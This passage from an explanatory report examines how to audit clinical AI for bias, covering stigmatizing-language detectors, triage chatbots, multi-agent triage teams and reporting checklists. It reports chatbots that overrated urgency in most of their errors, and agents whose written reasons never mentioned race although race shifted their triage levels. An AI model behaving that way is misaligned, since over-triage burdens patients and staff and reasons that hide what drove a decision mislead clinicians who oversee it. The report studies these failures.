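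9 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.18

That is a probability of about 16%. A hospital that applied a 10% cutoff to the uncorrected scores would flag passages with a true probability as low as 0.2%.

### A detector on 10,000 passages

Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 passages, of which 200 (2%) are stigmatizing. The table compares two possible settings.

| | 90% recall, 95% specificity | 70% recall, 99% specificity |
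|---|---|---|
| True flags | 180 | 140 |
| False flags | 490 | 98 |
| Misses | 20 | 60 |
| Precision | 27% | 59% |
| F1 score for the stigmatizing class | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Precision if 20% of passages were stigmatizing | 82% | 95% |

The first setting finds 40 more stigmatizing passages than the second but raises 392 more false alarms. It is better only if a miss is more than 9.8 times as bad as a false alarm (392/40).

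The last row shows why test results can mislead a hospital. Researchers often build test sets by searching for listed words, which makes stigmatizing passages far more common than in ordinary notes. These passages made up 19% and 27% of Landi and colleagues' two datasets. If the share were 20%, about four in five of the first setting's flags would be correct. In a hospital where the share was 2%, nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong, even with the same recall and specificity.

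The drop could be smaller if the hospital's software also searched for listed words first and passed only the matches to the detector, because the share of stigmatizing passages among the matches might then stay close to the share in the test. But the software would miss every stigmatizing passage that contained no listed word.

Sethi and colleagues' detector showed such a drop on the full set of Wisconsin notes, where stigmatizing language was rare. They suggest training on data with a realistic mix but did not test this.

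When the researchers asked the detector to explain 93 apparent false positives, it reversed its answer on 45. An addiction specialist judged that 10 of the 93 had been correct flags after all. Asking for an explanation might remove many false alarms, but the researchers tried it only on apparent false positives, so the detector might withdraw many correct flags too.

The 2% in the example is an assumption, and published figures vary widely. Chen and colleagues cite a large study that found stigmatizing language in 43% to 59% of several types of hospital note. Each note contains many passages, so the rate per passage could be much lower. Studies also define stigmatizing language differently. A hospital would need to label a random sample of its own text to predict how many flags would be wrong.

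### The trade-off built into F1

The F1 score favors the second setting, 0.64 to 0.41, without anyone having said how bad a miss is. Its formula can be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + misses)

Suppose a change to the detector finds one more stigmatizing passage at the price of k more false flags. The top of the fraction rises by 2. The bottom rises by 1 + k, because the detector gains a true positive, loses a miss and adds k false positives. F1 therefore improves only if 2/(1 + k) is larger than the current score, or:

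k < 2/F1 − 1

At an F1 of 0.64, one more correct flag offsets about two false ones. At 0.41 it offsets nearly four, and at 0.96 only about one. So the higher a detector's F1, the fewer false alarms it takes to cancel the gain from finding one more case, regardless of how much either error harms patients.

Detectors with the same F1 can also make very different errors. One that found 180 of the 200 stigmatizing passages and raised 183 false alarms would score 0.64, the same as the second setting, but would miss only a third as many stigmatizing passages. Landi and colleagues report their main results only as F1 scores, so a hospital can't tell from those results how many passages their detector would miss or how many of its flags would be wrong.

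### How clinicians respond to false alarms

Most of the evidence about trust comes from the alerts clinicians see when prescribing drugs. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction alerts, with a range of 49% to 96% across health systems. It also describes a hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

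If 92% of alerts are insignificant, an attentive clinician should override about that many. These figures therefore don't establish alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see too many warnings, although they are often taken as evidence of it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of inattention or unsafe care, since the clinician may have had a good reason. According to *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times, and still measure it inconsistently.

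Two findings suggest that clinicians become more likely to dismiss a useful alert as the number of alerts grows, but neither establishes this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes might make a common type of painkiller riskier. Each additional alert raised the likelihood of an override, but many of the alerts concerned repeat prescriptions for patients who had already tolerated the drug. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and surveyed them only once.

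Repeated false alarms may still make overriding a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that they can, and that clinicians then dismiss the occasional alert that would have prevented harm. If so, the cutoff rule is incomplete, because it assumes that clinicians act on every correct flag. In the 10,000-passage example, suppose they act on only 60% of correct flags at the first setting, because so many of its flags are wrong, but on 80% at the second. The first setting would then lead to 108 corrections (60% of 180) and the second to 112 (80% of 140). The first setting leads to more corrections only if clinicians act on its correct flags at least 78% as often as on the second setting's (140/180).

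Clinicians may lose trust in an alert that never seems to help, even when it warns of a serious problem. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* draws on interviews with 15 hospital clinicians in Boston. One said that false positives were tolerable for more serious problems, but another often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis warning and could not recall it ever revealing a new case.

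Clinicians can also trust a model too much. In a 2023 randomized study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. The immediate harm in this study came from clinicians following wrong advice, whereas people who want fewer false alarms worry that clinicians who learn to ignore wrong advice will ignore good advice too.

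No study seems to have directly measured how clinicians react when software flags the wording of their own notes. Sethi and colleagues propose alerting clinicians as they write, but did not test this. Reactions to drug alerts may be a poor guide, because a flag for stigmatizing language is a criticism of how the clinician described a patient. A wrong flag might therefore cause more resentment than a wrong drug alert, and a correct one might change how the clinician writes from then on.

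The burden of a false alarm also depends on how the software delivers it. A pop-up interrupts a clinician every time, while a reviewer can work through a weekly list without interrupting anyone. A hospital can therefore use a lower cutoff for a background review than for live alerts. The safety-net health system avoided alerts for some terms by changing its note templates, for example from "substance abuse" to "substance misuse".

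### What a missed phrase costs

The harm from missing a stigmatizing phrase is harder to measure than the harm from missing an emergency. Xavier and colleagues note that clinicians can copy a stigmatizing term from one note to the next, so one miss may influence many later readers. Sethi and colleagues cite evidence that terms such as "substance abuser" make clinicians' attitudes more negative and appropriate treatment less likely. But researchers have not established how much harm an average missed phrase causes, so nobody can calculate the right cutoff.

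Some misses are probably worse than others, and an audit that gives every miss the same weight ignores those differences. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* distinguishes between wording that labels patients as different, wording that blames them for their illness and wording that presents them as dangerous. Calling a distressed patient "combative" might lead staff to keep their distance or call security, which could do more immediate harm than calling a patient "noncompliant".

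Clinicians may not catch what a detector misses during ordinary editing. In Zhou and colleagues' study of AI-drafted notes, slightly more sections contained a listed term after clinicians edited them than before, although many of those terms were probably harmless.

### Emergencies that chatbots underrate

The harm from a miss is easier to see in triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 psychiatric cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist on the team checked them. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts of a case in one message. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, with an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately.

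Nearly all the chatbots' other mistakes were overcautious, with 763 of 786 wrong answers rating the case as too urgent. They overrated the urgency of 80% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more overall. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between urgency levels.

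The researchers could therefore improve accuracy by relabelling each chatbot's answers according to its tendencies, without missing more emergencies. They checked this on new messages describing the same cases, so relabelling might work less well on new cases. The chatbots' own confidence ratings would not have helped, because they were high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

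ChatGPT Health did much worse on emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, but its result depends heavily on which cases are counted. It under-triaged 52% of the asthma and diabetes emergencies, but the rate falls to 17% (33 of 192 responses) when the textbook emergencies are included. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, another medical chatbot, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark, always when it had symptoms and history but no test results or examination findings. The additional information didn't help ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged the emergency in 18 of 32 responses with it and 15 of 32 without it.

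The chatbots' explanations suggest that they erred in both tests because they gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar danger sign. ChatGPT Health often treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the psychiatric test, chatbots identified that a patient was deteriorating but pointed to the absence of suicidal intent or violence.

ChatGPT Health's separate warning for suicide risk was also unreliable. For a patient who had identified a method of suicide, a crisis message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 responses when the prompt also contained test results. Lowering the cutoff for urgency might not fix this kind of failure.

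Results from primary care are mixed too. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. The lowest under-triage rate may reflect a stricter definition that counted only harmful errors. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. In one study, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have sought care elsewhere, but others may have ignored the alarm, as clinicians sometimes do.

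### The projected trade in emergency departments

Ashour and El-Banna, as mentioned earlier, project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 emergency visits. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there are three or four more false escalations for each miss avoided. If they don't, there could be anywhere from about one to ten. A hospital that considers a missed critical illness more than ten times as bad as a false escalation would accept the tradeoff throughout that range.

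The researchers made these projections by applying sensitivity and specificity from published studies to a hypothetical 10,000 visits. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, they generally assumed 5% to 10%. Most of the models were machine-learning systems that use structured data such as vital signs, so the figures shouldn't be applied to chatbots.

The projection also assumes that workload rises in proportion to the number of errors. In a crowded department, the hundredth unnecessary escalation may do more harm than the first, because each patient who moves up the queue makes others wait. Ashour and El-Banna note that over-triage can worsen crowding and harm other patients, so false alarms can endanger patients even if clinicians never lose trust in the model.

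Their projections for patient groups are even weaker. They suggest that AI triage might reduce missed illness among some racial minorities and patients with limited English. But the projected savings for each group leave out the cost of false alarms, so a group with a few more correct escalations and many false ones would appear to benefit. The evidence comes largely from one before-and-after study without a control group, which the review rates at serious risk of bias.

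### Net benefit for each group

Net benefit counts both kinds of error on one scale. It takes the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss:

Net benefit = true positives − false positives × (C_FP / C_FN)

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients or passages. Before that division, the net benefit in the 10,000-passage example is 155.5 for the first setting and 135.1 for the second if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only five times as bad, the figures are 82 and 120.4. Using no detector has a net benefit of zero, so the first setting would be worse than using no detector if a miss were less than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm (490/180).

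An auditor can calculate net benefit separately for each patient group. In the first triage example, the model correctly escalated 90 urgent patients in group A and 70 in group B, with 40 and 20 false alarms respectively. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit is 86 for group A and 68 for group B, out of a possible 100 each. The groups have equal net benefit, at 50, only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad, and it was the same for both groups.

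Comparing total net benefit can mislead when one group is sicker. Suppose 200 of group B's 500 patients needed urgent care instead of 100, and the model's error rates stayed the same. Its net benefit for group B would rise to 138.5, above group A's 86, although the model would still be three times as likely to miss an urgent patient in group B as in group A. Dividing each group's net benefit by its number of urgent patients corrects this, giving 0.86 for group A and 0.69 for group B.

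The result still depends on how heavily someone chose to weigh a miss against a false alarm. An auditor can repeat the calculation with a range of weights and see whether the conclusion changes. Here, group B does worse whenever a miss counts for more than a false alarm, so people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree that the model serves group B less well.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

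If the scores are calibrated and each type of error is equally harmful in every group, the cutoff rule gives every group the same cutoff, but miss rates can still differ. Suppose clinicians usually express contempt bluntly in emergency notes and more subtly in obstetric notes. With a cutoff of 10%, a detector might miss 10% of the stigmatizing passages in emergency notes and 40% of those in obstetric notes.

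Xue and colleagues' experiment on gender-expansive patients' notes shows how large such gaps can be. With a cutoff of 0.5 for all notes, false positive rates for gender-expansive patients and others differed by 43 percentage points in an ordinary BERT model and by 16 points in the best model. The best model's published results imply that it wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless notes about gender-expansive patients and 10% of those about other patients. It also missed 22% of the stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients, compared with 15% of those about other patients.

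Choosing separate cutoffs for the two groups narrowed both gaps for that model. The researchers prioritized false positives because they saw the detector as an auditing tool, which should not wrongly flag notes about one group more often. Someone more worried about missed stigma would have prioritized the gap in misses.

One objection to separate cutoffs is that the same wording could be classified differently depending on whom it describes. When scores are calibrated and each type of error does the same harm in every group, separate cutoffs also increase the total expected harm. Definitions of fairness conflict here again, because equalizing error rates means giving up a common standard of risk. The objection is weaker if a miss does more harm in one group. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm for most patients and 20 times as bad for patients whom clinicians already tend to disbelieve,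 the rule itself gives cutoffs of 9% and 5%. But somebody would have to justify those harm ratios, and they can't be estimated from the available evidence.

Separate cutoffs also require software that can identify each patient's group. Xue and colleagues searched the notes for words such as "transgender" because the hospital's gender field often recorded sex assigned at birth. A detector using the same search would apply the wrong cutoff to gender-expansive patients whose notes didn't mention their identity.

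Changing the cutoff also cannot make a detector better at telling stigmatizing notes from harmless ones. Given one note of each kind, the best model scored the stigmatizing note higher about 92% of the time for other patients but only 80% of the time for gender-expansive patients. Moving the cutoff for gender-expansive patients could reduce their false alarms or their misses, but not both. Making both error rates equal across the groups would therefore mean more errors for the other patients.

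Much of the problem seems to have come from misgendering, which the researchers counted as stigmatizing. When they excluded it and retrained the model, the gap in false positive rates was 3.7 points with a single cutoff, compared with 6.7 points when they included misgendering and used separate cutoffs. But excluding misgendering would ignore a real harm to these patients, so training the detector on more examples of it would be a better remedy.

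## Whether testing a model tells us about the system a hospital runs

Most of the audits described so far sent cases directly to a model. In a hospital, the model follows a vendor's instructions, may pass its answer to other models, and often produces a draft that a clinician edits. Some people argue that researchers can test a model once and let every hospital reuse the result. Few hospitals have enough patients or staff to run a good audit, and a shared test can be much larger. Others argue that an auditor has to test the complete system, because each added part can create, hide or remove a difference in results between patients.

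A fair model can be part of an unfair system. Suppose a model recommends escalation for half the patients in each of two equally ill groups, so a test of the model finds no gap. If clinicians accept 90% of its recommendations for group A and 70% for group B, and escalate nobody else, the hospital escalates 45% of group A and 35% of group B. Clinicians could also compensate for a biased model.

### The same model in different products

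Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send thousands of questions. Patients use a product such as ChatGPT, which adds instructions and features that the developer doesn't fully disclose. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 50 health questions to GPT-5.3 through the API, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, three times each. It also compared GPT-5.4's answers through the API and through ChatGPT.

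The form of the answers differed a lot. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 268 words through the API and 377 in ChatGPT. It asked the user for more information in 54% of API answers, 76% of ChatGPT answers and 91% of ChatGPT Health answers. GPT-5.4 reversed the difference between the API and ChatGPT, asking for more information in 77% of API answers and 52% of ChatGPT answers, so a correction based on one version could make results less accurate for the next.

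The medical content differed much less. The researchers listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each answer added, then measured the overlap between the lists for two answers on a scale where 1 means identical lists. For GPT-5.3, the overlap averaged 0.65 between repeated answers from the same source and 0.62 between the API and ChatGPT. The levels of care that the answers named, such as self-care or an emergency visit, also varied only slightly more between sources than between repeats.

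This somewhat supports reusing test results, at least for a single question about symptoms. But Pu and colleagues did not compare patient groups, and they switched off the features most likely to matter, such as memory of earlier conversations and connected medical records. A system that stores a user's religion or income has information that a test question leaves out. ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, all of them about someone else's health. A parent asking about a child might therefore get a different product from the one an auditor tested.

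In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the white man used for comparison received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and how the researchers ran it. Young and Matthews therefore recommend testing each configuration that a hospital deploys. But they found few differences between patient groups in any configuration, so a test of one would have been a fairly good guide to whether race affected decisions in another, although it would not have reliably predicted how often the other prescribed a high dose.

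Public tests may also measure the wrong thing. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring* (2025) reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models, though not specifically in medicine. They often couldn't use public tests for stereotyping and similar harms, either because the tests didn't measure what they needed or because of practical and institutional obstacles.

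### When several models decide together

Some developers build teams of models that discuss a case before deciding, hoping the models will correct one another's mistakes as a group of doctors might. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether such teams also correct bias.

Each team had five copies of one model, called agents. The agents first rated a patient's urgency independently, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing some of the others' decisions. A final call to the same model, the synthesis step, read all five decisions and set the ESI level. The researchers tried five models with four ways of passing answers between agents:

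- every agent saw all the others
- the agents formed a ring and saw their two neighbors
- the agents formed a chain and saw only the one before
- one agent saw all the others, which saw only that agent

They ran all 20 combinations three times on 120 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED. The versions of a case differed only in the patient's race. For example, "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". The table shows, in ESI levels, how much more urgently the models rated the Black version, averaged over the four arrangements.

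| Model | First answers | Team's decision | Lowest and highest arrangement | Team's decision when told to correct for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.019 to 0.069 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.039 to 0.058 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.025 to 0.042 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.039 to 0.061 | 0.076 |

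All 20 combinations gave Black patients more urgent triage on average than white patients. Nearly all did the same for Hispanic and Asian patients, but by smaller amounts.

One case shows how discussion can preserve a gap. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure and a history of cardiac arrest. When the case described him as white, all five Qwen3 agents chose level 3 and stayed there. When it described him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, the two at level 3 had switched to level 2, leaving a one-level gap between the teams' unanimous answers.

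#### Whether a gap of 0.04 levels matters

A few hundredths of an ESI level sounds negligible, but ESI levels are whole numbers, so the average comes from a few patients who move a full level. When Qwen3 agents could all see one another, for instance, the team rated the Black version more urgent in 23 of 360 comparisons and the white version more urgent in 6. The difference of 17 comparisons gives the reported gap of 0.047:

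(23 − 6)/360 = 0.047

On average, then, race changed the level for a net four or five patients in every 100, about the same as DeepSeek's net 4.4% bias against women in EQUITRIAGE. In a busy emergency department, a bias of this size could change the order of the queue every day.

All 20 combinations gave results in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it may appear. Wang and colleagues report only descriptive figures, with no confidence intervals or significance tests. Twenty independent results would almost never all go the same way by chance, but these combinations used the same 120 cases, and each model appeared in four of them. If only the five models count as separate results, all five would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time.

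The individual decisions provide better evidence. Llama teams arranged in a chain rated the Black version more urgent 22 times and never rated the white version more urgent. Each case ran three times, so those 22 results came from at least eight different patients. Eight patients would all lean the same way by chance less than 1% of the time. The models' ordinary instability produces changes in both directions, so it can't readily explain this result. The direction of the bias therefore seems real for at least some of the models, although its size in any one combination is uncertain.

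That uncertainty affects the paper's claim that every model has an arrangement that amplifies its bias. Qwen3's gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047 when every agent could see the others, a difference of one decision in 360. MedGemma's gap in the ring arrangement ranged from 0.025 to 0.083 across three runs of the same cases. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion.

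#### Why accuracy looked equal

The researchers could check accuracy on only 60 of the cases, using the triage level in the hospital's records as the reference standard. The average errors for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any combination. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were equally competent for both groups but allocated care unequally.

Accuracy was almost certain to be similar across the groups, because moving one patient in 20 by one level can change the average error by at most 0.05. An audit that compares only average errors would therefore miss a bias of this size. The models were not very accurate for anyone, matching the recorded level in only 35% to 44% of their individual first answers. The teams usually erred by rating patients as less urgent than recorded, so moving a patient up a level was somewhat more likely to correct a mistake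 than to cause one, and four of the five models had slightly lower average errors for Black patients.

The white patients may have waited too long, so the gap doesn't show that Black patients got too much care. Wang and colleagues argue that either way, a patient's urgency should depend on the illness and not on a racial label, and that moving one group up the queue makes others wait.

### What a cross-version audit adds

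Wang and colleagues call it "disparity laundering" when each version of a case looks reasonable by itself, but the final decisions differ between versions and nothing in the system compares them. They recommend a cross-version audit, in which the auditor runs the complete system once for each description of the patient and compares the final decisions. This applies the counterfactual pair to the whole system instead of one model.

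The comparison is necessary because the agents' explanations did not show whether race affected their answers. In a separate run, Qwen3 and Mistral agents had to write a reason for each answer. The teams' final levels differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 comparisons, but none of the 1,983 reasons the agents gave for those decisions mentioned race.

The paper also argues that tests of individual models cannot certify a team, but its own results on race don't support this very well. Every model rated Black patients as more urgent before any discussion, so an auditor who tested the model alone with counterfactual pairs would have predicted the direction of the team's bias in all 20 combinations.

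Qwen3 showed no gap between men and women when its agents answered alone or in the team's final decisions, although the comparison by sex was meant to provide the stronger evidence that the two can differ. A gap did appear during discussion in the arrangement with one central agent, where recommendations for scans changed in ten cases, all towards the male version. But the researchers picked out those cases after looking at the results, and the gap disappeared before the team decided. A different system, especially one that combines several models and tools, might behave differently, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

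#### Fixes at the last step came too late

The researchers tried to correct the gap at the synthesis step by telling the model to ignore race and, separately, by removing race from the case it read. Neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02 levels in any combination, and some gaps grew. By then the five agents had already assigned their levels. If all five assign level 2, a model that summarizes their answers will usually assign level 2 as well, whether or not it knows the patient's race.

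Warning every agent about stereotypes and asking it to set them aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and more than doubled it for Phi-4. The instruction mentions race, which may have drawn attention to the label, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The proposed remedy gives each agent a different version of the patient, described as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no race stated. The agents then discuss the case, and the synthesis step reads the version without race. When every agent could see the others, this reduced the gap by 67% to 94%, depending on the model. However, that gap is the difference, at the end of the discussion, between the agent that read the Black version and the agent that read the white version. The team makes only one decision per case, so its final decision can't differ by the stated race, even if the agents disagree.

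The simpler method of removing race before any agent saw the case also guaranteed the same decision for every version, with similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method could still help when other details, such as the means of arrival, hint at a patient's race. They didn't test this, and changing only the racial label would leave those details in place. They describe the teams as research probes, not tools that any hospital uses.

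### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Clinicians may remove biased wording when they edit a model's draft. Zhou and colleagues, who searched notes for listed terms, could check this because they had both the AI drafts and the final notes from a pilot at the University of California, Irvine, where outpatient clinics used two commercial scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025.

Clinicians removed at least one listed term from 5.0% of all 66,297 sections and added at least one new term to 8.2%. Among the sections whose drafts contained any listed terms, they removed at least one from 23.2%.

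The most frequently removed term was "control", which accounted for 1,101 of the 4,014 removals and is often harmless. The most frequently added term was "states", as in "the patient states", which can cast doubt on a patient's account but often only reports it. Many of the counted edits may therefore have had little to do with stigma.

Even without "control" and "states", clinicians added more listed terms than they removed, by 5,246 to 2,846. Some of the other added terms express doubt or criticism more clearly. Clinicians added "apparently" 853 times, although it was not among the 30 most common terms in the drafts. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. Someone who audited only the drafts would miss the words clinicians added, and could blame the software for them after auditing only the final notes.

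The comparison excludes 32,034 pairs, a third of the original data, because the final section was empty. If clinicians sometimes discarded a section because they disliked its wording, the study undercounts removals. The study also doesn't break down the results by patient group, specialty or vendor, so it can't show whether clinicians added critical words more often for some patients than for others.

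### Guidelines for auditing a system in use

In a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*, Chen and Alsentzer argue that older methods of auditing algorithms don't suit language models, which take in complex text and produce humanlike prose. They propose guidelines for classifying and detecting the biases that can result, and apply them to software that drafts replies to patients' messages and to mental health chatbots, both already in use.

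The two examples need different audits. A clinician reads a drafted reply before the patient does, so an auditor needs the patient's message, the draft and the reply the clinician sent. If the drafts were equally thorough for English and Spanish speakers but clinicians shortened those for Spanish speakers, the difference would appear only in the final replies. With a chatbot, there may be no clinician to check the answers, so the auditor has to follow whole conversations. A small difference in the first reply can affect what the user says next.

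In 2025, Tara Templin and colleagues published a five-step audit framework for hospitals in *npj Digital Medicine*. Its steps include consulting the people affected, fitting the model to the local patient population and testing it on realistic clinical scenarios. Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* (2025) describes another framework, which scores ambient scribes on accuracy, fairness, coherence and resilience. Local testing addresses the objection that a general result may not apply to a particular hospital. It doesn't solve the problem of small groups, since a hospital with few Indigenous patients may still have too few to measure the model's errors for them reliably.

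### Language models as auditors

Reading thousands of drafts takes a lot of clinicians' time, so some researchers have asked whether a language model could read them instead. Ansari, Fanous and colleagues tested this in *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, presented at the 2026 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing. They used 1,146 answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to clinical prompts designed to provoke mistakes. Human reviewers had labelled 72 of them as biased because they contained discrimination or false stereotypes.

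Four models classified each answer as biased or unbiased. In one part of the test, GPT-4o wrote a critique of each GPT-4 answer before judging it. Across five prompt styles combined, it flagged 58% of the biased answers and 11% of the unbiased ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 12 of GPT-4's 20 biased answers and wrongly flag about 38 of the 362 unbiased ones. A clinician who read only the flagged answers would check about 50 instead of 382 but would miss about eight of the 20 biased ones.

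The smaller o1-mini raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o but missed more bias. Ansari and colleagues suggest using o1-mini when precision matters most. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The style of the prompt seemed to matter far more than the model. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to walk through the material in manageable parts, summarizing as it went, it found every biased answer and its F1 score was 0.93. With the other four prompts it scored between 0.22 and 0.32, even though one of them also asked for step-by-step reasoning. It is surprising that one phrase improved the score so much, especially since experts can disagree about which answers are biased. Someone should repeat the test on new answers before a hospital relies on it.

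*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that models that came close to human levels of agreement in one scoring format did not do so in others. The models also favored text written by language models. This would be a particular problem when comparing AI drafts with clinicians' edits, because the model doing the scoring could mark down the clinician's version for reasons unrelated to bias. The paper concludes that these models can help choose which outputs a clinician should review, but should not evaluate a working clinical system unsupervised.

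Even a perfect reader would miss some bias if it saw only one answer at a time. The explanations in the *Disparity Laundering* experiment, for example, contained no stereotypes. An auditing model could help compare large numbers of paired answers, but someone would first have to generate the pairs.

### Few audits of live systems

Very little of this evidence comes from systems that hospitals use to care for patients. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues' review included no study that directly assessed bias arising in deployment. Studies of live systems mostly examine quality, time saved or how much clinicians edit the output.

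Stanford Health Care has one of the largest collections of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes 146,681 sets, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's reply, gathered over about three months from 11 specialties. The researchers used them to study errors in the drafts. The variables they kept include the department and specialty but not the patient's race, sex, age or language, so their dataset could be used to compare drafts across specialties but not across patient groups.

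Other comparisons are much smaller. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) covers 51 messages. Clinicians gave higher ratings to replies from two systems managed by the institution than to drafts from Epic, which supplies many hospitals' record software, and thought the institution's replies would need less editing. This is more evidence that the choice of system affects quality, but 51 selected messages are too few to support many conclusions about patient groups.

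Hospitals could do better with data they already hold. If clinicians add a listed term to 8.2% of sections for most patients and 10% for one group, an auditor would need about 4,000 sections from each set of patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Irvine pilot produced more than 16 times that many sections in total. The auditor would need somewhat more than 4,000 because sections by the same clinician or about the same patient tend to be alike. The auditor would also have to read a sample to check that the added words were demeaning.

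## What an audit report must disclose, and what rules require

A hospital that audits its own system has to decide how much to disclose and how good the results must be for staff to keep using it. Some people want auditors to complete a standard checklist, so that anyone can see how they tested the system and which patients it served badly. Others want to require a minimum level of performance, because a tool can be unfair even when the report on it is complete and honest.

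The best argument for disclosure is that no single pass mark suits every use. Definitions of fairness conflict, and the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on what happens to patients who are flagged. If a report gives the counts of misses and false alarms, each hospital can decide how much weight to give each. But few hospitals have a statistician available to do this, and patients rarely see the report.

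If a pass mark limits only the gap between groups, a developer can meet it by missing more patients in the better-served group. A limit on each group's own miss rate avoids this, but someone still has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 15% and a model misses 5 of 50 urgent patients in a small group. The measured miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 21%. If only the measured rate counts, a model whose true miss rate is above 15% could pass. If the whole interval has to be below 15%, even a good model will fail in many small groups. Nobody can check either version without each group's counts, so a performance requirement also depends on disclosing them.

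### What the main checklists cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test models for predicting a diagnosis or outcome. Researchers should describe known health inequalities (item 3c), say whether they prepared the data and assessed outcomes consistently across groups (items 7 and 8a), and explain any steps they took to make the model fairer (item 14). Under item 23a, they should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups". But a study could satisfy this item with one summary score per group, without reporting misses and false alarms separately.

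*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended that checklist to language models. The new version has 19 main items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Researchers should give the model's name, version and last training date (6a), and the date on which they queried a closed model (7c). Fairness comes up in the items on data preparation (5d) and on interpreting the results (19a). However, the new version has no counterpart to the earlier checklist's item 23a, so researchers who follow it alone can leave out results for patient groups.

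The TRIPOD-LLM checklist is also vague about repeat runs. Item 6c mentions "consistency of outputs" as part of describing the prompts. Item 7a lists consistency among the measures of output quality, but that item doesn't apply to classification tasks, which would include assigning a triage level.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, for the data behind health AI. Eighteen are for people who build datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Dataset users should name in advance the groups at risk of worse performance or harm (2.2a), report results for each with a measure of uncertainty (2.2d), and then look for gaps in the results for other groups (2.2e). Developers who set different cutoffs for different groups should disclose and explain them (2.2f). Dataset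 builders should point out labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depend on one person's discretion (1.3f).

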